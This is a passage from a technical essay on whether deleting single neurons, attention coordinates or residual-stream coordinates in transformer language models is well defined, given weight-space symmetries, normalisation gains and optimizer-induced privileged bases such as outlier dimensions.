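The condition on σ is stricter than function preservation requires, because it must hold for every z, while the block only applies σ to vectors of the form W_in x + b. W_in typically maps its input to a space with four times as many dimensions, so these vectors occupy at most a quarter of the available dimensions. The proof for ReLU used vectors such as −e_j, which may never occur. A rewriting could therefore break the condition and still leave the function unchanged.

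For ReLU, a second argument starts from the function itself. The block's output,

f(x) = w_1 ReLU(r_1 · x + b_1) + w_2 ReLU(r_2 · x + b_2) + …

is made of flat pieces. It bends only where some r_u · x + b_u equals zero, which is the unit's boundary between on and off. As x crosses the boundary and the unit switches on, the matrix of slopes changes by w_u r_uᵀ. If no two units share a boundary, someone who could evaluate f at any x, without seeing the weights, could locate each bend and measure it. The location gives r_u and b_u up to a common factor, and the size of the bend gives w_u up to the inverse factor.

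The best support for neuron deletion is that the activation function makes a ReLU unit visible in the function the network computes, like a corner in a graph. A value coordinate produces no such corner.

The bend does leave open on which side the unit is active, since ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) bend by the same amount at zero. Their difference is ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so reversing a unit changes the output by a linear term. Several units can be reversed together if their linear terms add up to zero. For two inputs s and t,

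ReLU(s) + ReLU(t) + ReLU(−s − t) = ReLU(−s) + ReLU(−t) + ReLU(s + t)

Deleting the first unit on the left removes ReLU(s), and no unit on the right computes ReLU(s). Deletion therefore fails the function-level test here, even though the three boundaries differ. But this example only works if the weights balance exactly, which would be a coincidence in a trained network.

### Split neurons and ReLU pairs

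When two units share a boundary, the function determines only their combined bend. The simplest case is a split neuron. Suppose a block has a unit with activation a and outgoing vector w, and a spare unit that contributes nothing. An engineer can copy the first unit's incoming weights to the spare unit and give both the outgoing vector w/2. The output is the same, because aw/2 + aw/2 = aw, but deleting either copy now removes only half of the original unit's contribution.

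The copies can split w unequally, carrying αw and (1 − α)w for any number α. With α = 3 they carry 3w and −2w, so deleting the second copy triples the original unit's effect. The possible damage has no upper limit, as in a linear layer with a skewed basis.

A spare unit also makes the labels less fixed. If α moves gradually from 1 to 0, the whole unit moves from one slot to another without changing the network's function, and the old slot becomes free for another unit. Zhao and colleagues report a related 2021 theorem by Şimşek and colleagues. In a tanh network with no redundant units, adding one unit per layer joins all the reordered versions of the network into a single connected set.

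Exact copies of a neuron are not a serious problem for a method such as selective pruning. They have identical activations and therefore identical scores, so the method deletes both or neither unless its cutoff falls between them. Deleting both removes the whole term. An engineer can also look for neurons whose incoming weights are positive multiples of each other and merge these copies before pruning.

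Pairs of units that point in opposite directions cause more trouble. Since t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), two ReLU units can pass a number through unchanged, and 2r units can pass a vector z with r coordinates. They can do so in any basis, because for every invertible G

G⁻¹(ReLU(Gz) − ReLU(−Gz)) = z

The two units in each pair share a boundary and their bends cancel, so the function is the same for every choice of G. A ReLU layer can therefore contain a linear layer without restricting the choice of G.

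Suppose four ReLU units carry the pre-activations (1, 1) for fact A and (1, −1) for fact B, so that the outputs are p + q and p − q, as in the linear layer. With G equal to the identity, deleting the unit that computes ReLU(z_1) damages both facts, as deleting unit 1 did in the linear layer. With G = R, fact A activates only one unit and fact B activates only a different one, so deleting A's unit reduces A's output to zero and leaves B untouched. Both files compute the same function for every input, and every unit in them has an activation function.

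Newer activation functions do not prevent this. GELU(t) − GELU(−t) equals tΦ(t) + tΦ(−t), which is t, and the same holds for SiLU. In a SwiGLU block, two units with gate pre-activations g and −g, the same up value u, and outgoing vectors w and −w together contribute w(g × u). Swapping g and u leaves this contribution unchanged, which is not true in general for a single SwiGLU unit.

It is unclear why a transformer would build many such pairs, since the residual stream already carries x past the block. One possible use is erasing information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons read a component of the stream and write back its negative to free the space. One ReLU unit can do this only for values of one sign, so removing the component completely would take a pair. An engineer can look for pairs as for copies, but with incoming weights that are negative multiples of each other.

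### Units that are nearly linear on the data

An activation function can also have little effect on the inputs it receives. LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by a slope s instead of replacing them with zero. Godfrey and colleagues find that its allowed basis changes are the same as for ReLU at any usual slope except 1, where the function becomes the identity and every invertible matrix is allowed. But at s = 0.99, the rotation R barely changes the output. The vector (1, −1) becomes (1, −0.99) in the original file and (1, −1) in the rotated one, a difference of 0.01, compared with 1 for ReLU. The error shrinks smoothly as s approaches 1, even though the set of allowed basis changes expands only at s = 1 itself.

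Deleting a ReLU unit can also depend on the choice of basis, as it does for value coordinates. A unit that is active on every input in a dataset computes the identity there. For a group of such units, the engineer can replace z with Gz + k, where k is a constant vector large enough to keep every coordinate positive on the data. ReLU still computes the identity, so the engineer can undo G in the outgoing weights and k in the output bias. The two files agree on the whole dataset, but the effect of deleting a unit now depends on G. Their outputs could differ only on an input that turns off one of the units in either file.

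Zhao and colleagues call a change of this kind a data-dependent symmetry, meaning that it preserves the output only on certain inputs. In their extreme case, the activations are never all zero, and on any single input the outgoing weights can compensate for *any* invertible change to the incoming ones. This is possible because one input produces one activation vector, and a matrix can map a nonzero vector to any vector. Agreement on a handful of prompts is therefore weak evidence that two files compute the same function.

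GELU is nearly linear in two ranges. Close to zero, GELU(t) is about t/2 + 0.4t², so for pre-activations between −0.1 and 0.1 the curved part is at most about 8% of the linear part. Above 3, GELU(t) differs from t by less than 0.2%. An engineer could mix units whose pre-activations stay within one of these ranges and introduce only a small error. Units with pre-activations close to zero each contribute little, though the combined contribution of many such units might be significant.

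A GELU unit's output is near zero when its pre-activation is near zero, where the function is roughly linear, and also when its pre-activation is far below zero, where the unit is off. Pochinkov and Schoots' observation that most units are near zero most of the time therefore does not show that most GELU units are in the linear range. A histogram of pre-activations on the forget and retain sets would distinguish the two cases. It is worth making before anyone treats a deleted unit as more than a coordinate of the stored file, because if a unit stays in a linear range on both sets, its activation function acts as a linear function on that data.

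### What the uniqueness theorems assume

Several theorems state when a network's function determines its weights, apart from known changes such as reordering neurons. The weights are then called identifiable up to those changes. These theorems matter here because they cover every weight file with the same function, including files that no single matrix A connects. Zhao and colleagues collect the main results.

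Sussmann proved the classic result in 1992 for tanh networks with a single hidden layer. If two such networks compute the same function and neither could do so with fewer units, their weights agree up to reordering and changes of sign. The condition on size rules out split neurons, because merging the copies would give a smaller network. It also rules out opposite pairs, which are split neurons too because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t).

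Two later results cover whole classes of activation function, but not GELU or SiLU, the ones used in current language models. Albertini and Sontag's 1993 theorem requires the activation function's second derivative to be zero at an input of zero, but it is about 0.8 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU. Kůrková and Kainen's 1994 theorem covers functions that level off at both ends, but GELU and SiLU keep growing for large positive inputs.

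There is no equally clean theorem for ReLU networks. In 2020, Petzka and colleagues showed that networks with one hidden layer have only the reordering and rescaling symmetries if no two units share a boundary. The balanced units described above are another exception, which occurs at particular weight settings. Also in 2020, Rolnick and Kording recovered the weights of deeper networks from the boundaries between their linear regions, under an assumption about how those regions relate to the linear functions the network computes.

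Bui Thi Mai and Lampert found a set of weight settings with no further symmetries for networks whose layers never get wider, and Grigsby and colleagues found one for networks whose layers are all wider than the input. Both sets have positive measure, which means that settings drawn at random have some chance of falling in them. Neither result shows that *almost all* settings lack further symmetries, and training does not draw weights at random. In Grigsby and colleagues' experiments, the chance of having no hidden symmetry rose with width and fell with depth. A large language model is both wide and deep, so this evidence suggests that its width makes hidden symmetries less likely but its depth makes them more likely.

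None of these theorems covers a trained transformer language model, which has attention, normalisation and usually GELU or a gated activation function. The argument from bends also relies on moving x continuously across a boundary, but a language model takes sequences of tokens, and there are only finitely many of these at a given maximum length. Two models could agree on every sequence and still bend in different places between those inputs. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues gave conditions in 2023 under which agreement on only part of the input space is enough for ReLU networks, and a result for language models would need similar conditions.

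An engineer can still check a particular checkpoint for the known exceptions by comparing incoming weights and recording pre-activations. If a unit has no copy or opposite partner and its activation function is clearly nonlinear on the data, the only known exception left is an improbable balance of weights. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the unit's deletion is function-level and doesn't depend on the file. No comparable check could provide such evidence for a value coordinate.

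## The case that attention and residual coordinates are not real targets

No activation function acts separately on each coordinate of an attention head or the residual stream. Many changes of basis there leave the network's computation unchanged, so deleting a coordinate is ambiguous, much as it is in a purely linear layer. Position encodings and normalisation rule out some of these changes, so which ones are possible varies across the network.

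### Value coordinates

A head's softmax acts only on the weights between tokens, so value coordinates have all the freedom of a linear layer. Take any invertible matrix G, and replace W_V with GW_V and W_O with W_O G⁻¹. The values become Gv_j, and the head averages them with the same weights as before:

Σ_j A_ij G v_j = G Σ_j A_ij v_j = G r_i

The new output matrix turns this into W_O G⁻¹G r_i = W_O r_i, which is the original output. The weights A_ij stay the same because they depend only on the queries and keys. Zhao and colleagues list this freedom among the symmetries of multi-head attention, with a separate G for each head.

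Deleting one value coordinate, like deleting a unit between two matrices, therefore subtracts something that depends on the basis. Deleting the coordinate after attention has mixed the tokens doesn't help. Coordinate k of r_i is a weighted average of coordinate k of the values, so the edited head is the same either way. Pochinkov and Schoots' "value" and "pre-out" neurons differ only in the activations used to compute the score.

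A 2025 theorem by Tran and others, cited in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026), shows that an attention layer has no more freedom than this if every matrix in every head has full rank and no two heads have the same product of query and key matrices. Almost all weight settings meet both conditions. When they are met, two layers that compute the same function differ only in the order of their heads, the value basis of each head and a similar choice of basis for its queries and keys. The 2026 paper proves a matching result for rotary position encoding, a way of marking token positions that restricts the choice for queries and keys but not for values. Its proof uses a kind of independence between heads, meaning that if the outputs of heads with different attention patterns add up to zero for every input, each of those outputs must be zero.

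Both theorems also imply that a whole attention head is a well-defined target for deletion. The layer's function determines the product W_O W_V of each head, so removing a head has the same effect on the layer in every equivalent file. However, the theorems cover only a single attention layer that receives arbitrary vectors, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete result for a deep model.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. The engineer can still choose any G for each shared value head, but must then apply the same G⁻¹ to the output matrix of every query head in the group. In a layer with 32 query heads and 8 value heads of 128 coordinates each, the choice of value bases has 8 × 128² = 131,072 free parameters, compared with 524,288 if every query head had its own value head.

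Software already uses this freedom. *GaugeQuant* (2026) learns a rotation for each value head so that the weights lose less accuracy when stored with fewer bits. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) fits one rotation per shared value head to align two models before transferring a skill between them. After either step, a list of value coordinates made beforehand no longer refers to the same parts of the head.

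Separate training runs also seem to arrive at different bases. Tran and colleagues took six-layer image and text models with four heads per layer, replaced the first attention layer with a freshly initialised one, and trained only that layer, using several random seeds. They then blended pairs of the resulting models and measured the barrier, meaning how far the blends performed below the two originals. Matching the heads alone left 41% to 96% of the barrier, depending on the dataset and the measure. Fitting a change of basis inside each head as well left 7% to 11%. These changes do not alter what either model computes, so the improvement must come from lining up coordinates that the two runs had arranged differently. But the fit also covered queries and keys, so it does not show how much the value bases alone differed.

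### Queries and keys

Before scaling, the score between two tokens is the dot product q · k of a query and a key. If the engineer multiplies W_K by G and W_Q by the transpose of G⁻¹, the score stays the same:

(G⁻ᵀq) · (Gk) = qᵀG⁻¹Gk = q · k

The original transformer encodes a token's position by adding a vector to the input before W_Q and W_K act, so a matching change to the key coordinates still cancels any invertible change to the query coordinates in the attention scores. Query and key coordinates can therefore be changed as freely as value coordinates.

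Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. It groups the d coordinates of a head into d/2 pairs and rotates each pair, in both queries and keys, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. If R(τ) is the combined rotation for two tokens τ positions apart, the score is qᵀR(τ)k. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) works out which changes survive. Multiplying W_Q by Λ and W_K by Λ′ preserves every score if and only if

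ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) for every τ

At τ = 0 there is no rotation, so Λ′ must be the inverse of Λᵀ, as before. The condition then becomes R(τ)Λ′ = Λ′R(τ), which means that rotating and changing the basis must give the same result in either order. Since the pairs turn at different speeds, Λ′ cannot mix them. It can only rotate each pair and scale its two coordinates equally.

That leaves two free numbers per pair, or 128 for a head with 128 coordinates, compared with 16,384 for an arbitrary matrix. Grouped-query attention reduces the total further because the heads in a group share keys. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts GD free parameters for G key groups with heads of size D, compared with HD² for H separate heads without RoPE. For the layer with 32 query heads and 8 key heads, that is 1,024 instead of 524,288. *GaugeQuant* leaves the query-key rotations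 alone because they have too few parameters to be useful for compression.

Even this small freedom makes deleting one coordinate ambiguous. Suppose a pair has query coordinates (q₁, q₂) and key coordinates (k₁, k₂), and RoPE turns it by an angle α between two tokens. Deleting the first coordinate from both the query and the key leaves only q₂k₂ cos α of the pair's contribution, but an allowed rotation of the pair changes q₂ and k₂. Deleting the whole pair avoids this problem because no allowed change mixes one pair with another. The pair can even be identified across files by its speed of rotation. But removing it changes which tokens a head attends to, not what the head copies from them, so it is at best an indirect way to remove a fact.

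Some models restrict the basis further with query-key normalisation. They divide each query and key by its root mean square, which is its length up to a constant factor, and then multiply every coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Write γ_u for the product of the query gain and the key gain on coordinate u. Without RoPE, the score is then proportional to

Σ_u γ_u q_u k_u / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

A change of basis must be a rotation or a reflection, apart from an overall scale, to keep the lengths in the denominator the same up to a constant. It must also keep the numerator a sum with one term per coordinate. If the γ_u all differ in size, the only rotations and reflections that do this are those that reorder the coordinates and change their signs. RoPE doesn't allow any further changes of basis, because every change must still work at distance zero.

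Query-key normalisation is an exception to the case against attention coordinates. When the gains differ, deleting one query-key coordinate has an exact counterpart after every allowed change of basis, even though no activation function is involved. This is because the gains act between the normalisation and the dot product, and no weight matrix follows them that could absorb them. A change of basis can still mix coordinates with equal gains, and the case against value coordinates is unaffected.

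### One rotation for the whole residual stream

In physics, a theory has gauge invariance when different mathematical descriptions represent the same physical state. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) applies this idea to a full stack of transformer layers. Each head has two free matrices, one for its queries and keys and one for its values and output. The residual stream has a single free rotation that all the layers share.

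The rotation has to be the same at every layer because each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the sum would be meaningless if the two vectors were in different bases. To rotate the stream by Q, the engineer multiplies every matrix that writes to it by Q on the left and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ on the right. Since QᵀQ = I, the rotation cancels wherever a layer reads the stream, so the queries, keys, values and feed-forward activations are unchanged.

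Van Nierop considers models with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes the component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), so the rotation must leave that vector in place. For n_t layers with n_h heads of size d_h and a residual stream of length d_e, the number of redundant parameters is

2 n_t n_h d_h² + ½(d_e − 1)(d_e − 2)

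The total for GPT-2 is 1,473,409, or about 1.3% of the model. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, van Nierop gives 201 million, or 0.3%. That figure is too high because LLaMA uses RoPE. Replacing d_h² with d_h for the queries and keys lowers it to about 118 million.

Van Nierop is concerned with wasted computation, and for that purpose the percentages are small. We can infer little from them about deletion, because in the layer with two facts, a single angle determined whether removing a unit erased only fact A or damaged both facts.

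### Gains and the axes of the stream

Normalisation layers in the residual stream usually also have a gain for each coordinate. Van Nierop's transformations leave these gains out. Sweeney (2026) includes them in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* and finds far less freedom to change the basis.

RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use, skips the subtraction of the mean:

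RMSNorm(x)_i = γ_i x_i / √(mean of the squared coordinates of x)

A rotation or reflection Q does not change the mean square, so the denominator causes no difficulty. Multiplying by the gains is the same as applying a diagonal matrix Γ, and in the new basis this becomes QΓQᵀ. A weight file has room for only d gains, so the new matrix must be diagonal as well. With two coordinates, gains of 1 and 2 and a 45-degree rotation, it is

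[1.5 0.5; 0.5 1.5]

and no list of two gains can represent that. If all the gains differ, the only matrices that keep Γ diagonal are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and may flip the sign of each. The gains move along with their coordinates but do not change sign, because each flip occurs twice in QΓQᵀ and cancels.

LayerNorm allows even fewer changes of basis. The engineer can reorder the coordinates and flip all their signs together, but nothing else. Flipping only the first sign in the vector (1, 2, 3) changes its mean from 2 to 4/3, so the model would subtract a different number from every coordinate. Flipping all the signs changes the mean to −2, which causes no trouble if the engineer also flips the signs of the constants that LayerNorm adds at the end.

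The result for RMSNorm requires any two coordinates to have different gains in at least one normalisation, not in every one. All the normalisations act on the same residual stream, so two coordinates can mix only if their gains are equal at every normalisation. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public checkpoints with between 360 million and 1.2 billion parameters. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, 345 of the 2,048 coordinates had the same gain, but no two coordinates in any of the five models had equal gains at every normalisation.

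An engineer can get around this restriction by storing WΓ in place of W, the matrix that follows a normalisation, and setting the gains to 1. This works because W receives Γx divided by the root mean square of x. The gain matrix is then I, and QIQᵀ = I for every rotation Q, so all rotations are available again. According to Sweeney, SliceGPT and QuaRot both absorb the gains in this way before rotating the stream. SliceGPT then compresses the model by deleting rows and columns, so the coordinates it removes belong to a basis it has already chosen. For LayerNorm, the engineer must also subtract the mean from everything that enters the stream, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

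### Is a basis fixed by gains a fact about the function?

The argument for treating residual coordinates as real targets is that developers store the gains separately. Many tools depend on that format when they move coordinate lists, adapters and other data between checkpoints. If these tools must keep working without mixing coordinates, signed permutations are the right changes to allow, and this is the case Sweeney set out to study. An engineer who deletes residual coordinates from ordinary checkpoints may never encounter a rotated one.

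But the function-level test covers every file that computes the same function, including those with absorbed gains. These files can keep the original format, with each gain set to 1. The original file and a rotated one can run on the same software and give the same outputs, up to rounding. Deleting coordinate 17 removes the component along one of the original axes in the first file, and along a mixture of many of them in the second. Across all rotations of a stream of length 4,096, the possible deletions of one coordinate form a continuous family with 4,095 free parameters.

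The function does not determine the gains either. An engineer can double γ_i at one normalisation and halve column i of every matrix that reads from it without changing the outputs. Other factors can make the gains all different or all equal, so the condition in Sweeney's theorem depends on how the weights are stored, not just on the function they compute. Sweeney accepts this limit, stating that the theorem concerns the weights in their native form, not every set of weights that gives the same outputs.

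The axes of the residual stream therefore depend only on how the model is written down. A ReLU unit is better defined because it puts a bend in the function. A query-key coordinate under normalisation with different gains is also better defined, because nothing can absorb those gains. The architecture does not single out residual coordinates in either of these ways. Whether training singles them out in some other way is a separate question.

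### Changed names and changed targets

Suppose a developer publishes a list of units to delete, and someone applies it to an equivalent model file with disappointing results. The file may still contain the intended units under different numbers, in which case the user can translate the list or run the selection method again. The problem is more serious if no coordinate in the file has the intended effect when deleted, because then the target itself has changed and no new list of single units will work.

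Sweeney's Proposition 8.1 shows that the only rotations and reflections that merely rename coordinates are signed permutations. Deleting coordinate i removes the component along e_i. After a change of basis Q, the same edit removes the component along Qe_i. This deletes a single coordinate in the new basis only if Qe_i is e_j or −e_j for some j. If this holds for every i, Q is a signed permutation. Conversely, a signed permutation turns the deletion of any set of coordinates into the deletion of a set of the same size. Under any other rotation or reflection, at least one deletion becomes an edit that spreads over several coordinates. Kim's result for linear layers is similar, except that coordinates there can also change scale.

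The proposition shows which changes are harmless, but not which ones the architecture permits. When the gains are stored separately and all differ, the architecture permits exactly the harmless changes. Once an engineer has absorbed the gains, it also permits harmful rotations.

Sweeney tested the harmless kind in a series of audits. Each audit takes a method that names coordinates, relabels the model with a random permutation (signed if the model uses RMSNorm), and checks that the outputs stay the same. It then compares the coordinates named before and after relabelling, first directly and then after mapping the new names back to the original labels.

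The first requirement held in seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, BERT and an image classifier. On a small set of test inputs, no output score changed by more than 0.00013, which is consistent with rounding error. Changes that are not valid under the theory had large effects. For example, flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed a score by as much as 105.8.

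One group of audits used steering vectors, which a user adds to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal had almost exactly the same effect after relabelling, with an average error below 0.00003. But on average, only 0.05 of their ten largest coordinates matched the original ten for sentiment, and none did for the other two. Another audit ranked coordinates in four language models by multiplying each activation by its gradient. After relabelling, none of the top ten matched the original ten, but all ten matched once the coordinates were mapped back.

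These low overlaps are less alarming than they sound. If a random relabelling scatters ten coordinates over 2,048 positions, an average of about 0.05 coordinates should land on the original ten, which is what Sweeney found for sentiment. The recovery to 10 out of 10 also follows from the algebra, so the audits mostly confirm that the software applies the relabelling correctly.

A user who does not know the relabelling can sometimes work it out from activations. Sweeney ran both versions of a model on the same texts and paired coordinates by the absolute value of their correlation. This recovered every position and sign in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 22 tokens were enough for TinyLlama. Pairing by signed correlation found only about half of the positions, because a coordinate whose sign has been flipped correlates negatively with its original.

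Flipping a coordinate's sign doesn't change the effect of setting it to zero, but an edit that added a positive amount must add a negative amount after the flip. Sweeney demonstrated this with a LoRA adapter, a small trained update to the weights, that classified the sentiment of film reviews with 94.5% accuracy on the original Qwen2.5-1.5B. After the relabelling, applying both the reordering and the sign flips to the adapter gave 94.4% accuracy, but applying the reordering alone gave 52.3%, about the same as using no adapter.

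The audit closest to unlearning concerns the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, they pointed to unit 2141 in layer 9 and unit 1122 in layer 10. Relabelling the residual stream would not affect these indices, because the feed-forward activations stay the same, so Sweeney reordered the feed-forward units instead. The block's output changed by at most about 0.00003, but the published indices no longer referred to the same units. Sweeney reports zero raw overlap in every audit (from 0 out of 2 to 0 out of 10).

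Sweeney opens the paper by calling the question "which neuron is this?" ill-posed until someone fixes the coordinate system. For BERT's feed-forward units, this is true only of the unit's number, because deleting the renumbered unit still removes the same contribution. The problem is worse for an attention value coordinate, because an equivalent model file may contain no unit with the same effect. None of the audits applies a rotation that mixes coordinates, so they show that a unit's name can change but not that the target can.

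### Place by place

The answers in the last column use the function-level sense of "well defined" and assume that only the changes in the middle column are possible.

| Place | Changes that keep the function the same | Is deleting one unit well defined? |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | reordering; also rescaling for ReLU and for the ungated branch of SwiGLU | yes, apart from copies, opposite pairs and units that are nearly linear on the data |
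| Value coordinates | any invertible matrix for each value head | no |
| Query-key coordinates without RoPE | any invertible matrix for each key head | no |
| Query-key coordinates with RoPE | a rotation and an even scaling of each pair | no for one coordinate, yes for a whole pair |
| Query-key coordinates with normalisation and different gains | at most reordering and changes of sign | yes |
| Whole attention heads | reordering | yes, as far as the layer's own output is concerned |
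| Residual coordinates, RMSNorm with separate, different gains | reordering and changes of sign | only among files that keep the gains separate |
| Residual coordinates, LayerNorm with separate, different gains | reordering and one global change of sign | only among files that keep the gains separate |
| Residual coordinates, gains absorbed | any rotation or reflection, for LayerNorm once the mean subtraction has moved too | no |

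## The case that training fixes a basis where the architecture does not

Many weight files compute the same function as a given checkpoint, but developers use the one that training produced, and training may treat some axes differently from others. A basis is privileged in the training sense if its coordinates have statistical properties that disappear when the activations are randomly rotated. If the stored basis is privileged in this sense, defenders of coordinate-based methods can argue that its coordinates carry information about the model, even where the architecture would have allowed any other basis.

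### Outlier dimensions

Tim Dettmers found that certain residual coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. This would be surprising if the basis were arbitrary, because a large feature would then point in a random direction and contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, or roughly 3% when d is 1,280.

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues looked for these outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. They counted any value with a magnitude above 6 as an outlier. On a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with at least one outlier.

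The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the coordinates x of one token's activation vector, with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

kurtosis = average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴

The fourth power weights extreme values heavily. If all 1,280 coordinates come from a standard normal distribution, the kurtosis is about 3. Changing one coordinate to 20 raises it to about 74.

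The neutral value is 3 because that is the kurtosis of a normal distribution, and activations in an arbitrary basis should be roughly normal. In such a basis, each feature is a random direction, which can be generated by drawing every coordinate independently from the same normal distribution and then rescaling the vector. When the space has many dimensions, the coordinates still look like normal draws after rescaling. An activation vector is a weighted sum of features, and a sum of independent normal variables is also normal. A kurtosis above 3 therefore indicates a privileged basis. A kurtosis of exactly 3 doesn't rule one out, since the activations of the features might themselves be normally distributed.

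The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to them, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. The stored basis is therefore not a typical member of the family of equivalent bases.

### Looking for the cause

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy-tailed activations because its mean subtraction and its gains depend on the basis. Elhage and colleagues trained a model using a version with no mean subtraction and a single gain for the whole vector. This model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

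Another possible cause was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. With the new normalisation, rotating the weights should leave the function unchanged except for rounding errors. Random rotations increased the loss on average, but by far less than the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

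Rounding might still matter during training, so Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, the same rotation separates the residual stream from every layer, so all the layers share one basis and the stream has another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read from the stream and every write to it has its own rotation. Both models matched the ordinary model's loss almost exactly, and in both the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3.

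The shared-rotation model still had outliers in the basis in which its layers compute, with tails about as heavy as in the ordinary model. In the independent-rotations model, the corresponding activations had only small tails, mainly in the early layers. Outliers therefore seem to form along the coordinates of the weight matrices, and mostly when all the layers share those coordinates.

Since all these models performed equally well, a transformer does not need outliers along the residual coordinates to learn. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the alignment is probably a side effect of training. They tentatively attributed it to Adam, the optimizer that updates the weights, because it was the strongest basis-dependent operation left. They did not rule out another, unidentified cause.

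### Why Adam has preferred axes

Plain gradient descent subtracts ηg from the weights, where g is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its squared gradient. Apart from some small corrections, it subtracts ηm/√v. Adam therefore scales each weight's step separately, so a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient.

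Suppose a model has two weights and the first gradient is (3, 4). Gradient descent subtracts η(3, 4). Adam's m/√v on this step is (3/3, 4/4), so Adam subtracts η(1, 1). Now rotate the axes until the gradient becomes (5, 0). Gradient descent subtracts η(5, 0), which is the same update as before written in the new axes. Adam subtracts η(1, 0), which is η(0.6, 0.8) in the original axes and points in a different direction from η(1, 1). Swapping the two weights or flipping their signs doesn't change Adam's update in this way. Gradient descent is therefore equivariant under all rotations and signed permutations, but Adam is equivariant only under signed permutations.

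*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) confirms this on a matrix-fitting problem with internal coordinates that can be rotated freely. When Adam started from weights with these coordinates permuted and some of their signs flipped, undoing that change after 40 steps recovered the original run's weights up to rounding error. With a general rotation, the weights differed by 91% of their size even after the rotation was undone, and the fitted matrix differed by about a third of its size. With gradient descent, the differences were only rounding errors in both cases.

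However, the stored basis gave no better results than the rotated ones across 12 problems. The starting weights were random and had no preferred direction, so no basis could be best for Adam on average. Adam favours whichever axes the developer starts with. Those axes are unrelated to the problem, although training may then arrange features along them.

The most direct test for language models is to train the same model twice, changing only the optimizer. In a model with 12 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam. It stayed near 0 with gradient descent plus momentum, which is also equivariant under rotations. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so this comparison is practical only for very small models.

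Adam can train a model worse when the parameters are rotated, but this does not contradict the equal losses that Elhage and colleagues found. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam trains a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model significantly worse when a rotation mixes all of the parameters. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) also finds that performance worsens as the rotation covers more of the model, although one narrow kind of rotation does no harm. A rotation of all the parameters can mix an entry of W_V with an entry of W_out, so it is not a basis change for any activation vector. These results therefore show that Adam benefits from how the weights are laid out, not that it needs a particular basis for the residual stream.

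### Training without outliers

Evidence from larger models suggests that Adam is not the only cause. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) aimed to train models that remain accurate when each weight and activation is stored in 4 bits. Outliers make this difficult because the largest value determines how coarsely all the others are rounded.

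Park and colleagues replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole. Any gradient matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ contains the singular values. Muon drops Σ and steps along UVᵀ. Rotating the rows or columns of the gradient rotates UVᵀ in the same way, so Muon has no preferred axes.

In models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, switching from Adam to Muon lowered excess kurtosis only from 1,818.56 to 1,575.12 when Park and colleagues kept Adam for the token embeddings. In a run that didn't use Adam at all, it was 361.35.

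Park and colleagues then tried two changes to the architecture. One gives each normalisation a single gain instead of one per coordinate. The other adds a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread out outliers that form there. With Muon and only one of these changes, excess kurtosis was 66.69 or 703.23, depending on the change. With Muon and both changes, it was 0.04, and it stayed low when they extended training to a trillion tokens.

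*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) rightly warns that researchers must separate the optimizer's contribution to this result from the architecture's. Elhage and colleagues found outliers using Adam without separate gains, and Park and colleagues found them using Muon with separate gains. Several coordinate-by-coordinate operations may each be enough to produce outliers. The 12-million-parameter experiment shows that Adam can determine whether outliers appear in a small model, but not that removing it would be enough to prevent them in a large one.

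The model without outliers was about as capable as the one trained with Adam, averaging 41.4 on ten benchmarks before any rounding, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model. This is further evidence that language models can store what they learn without concentrating large activations in a few coordinates.

Training may also favour some axes inside attention heads, since Adam updates the entries of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O separately. Park and colleagues examined heads that direct much of their attention to one token, often the first in the text. In the Adam-trained model, a few query and key coordinates in these heads were very large, whereas in the outlier-free model the magnitude was spread over many coordinates. The comparison does not cover value coordinates, which unlearning methods are more likely to target.

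### Coordinates that survive fine-tuning

If training gives coordinates a lasting role, related models should use them in similar ways. To test this, Sweeney matched the residual coordinates of different models by absolute correlation, as in the relabelling experiments. A coordinate keeps its slot if its match has the same index in the other model.

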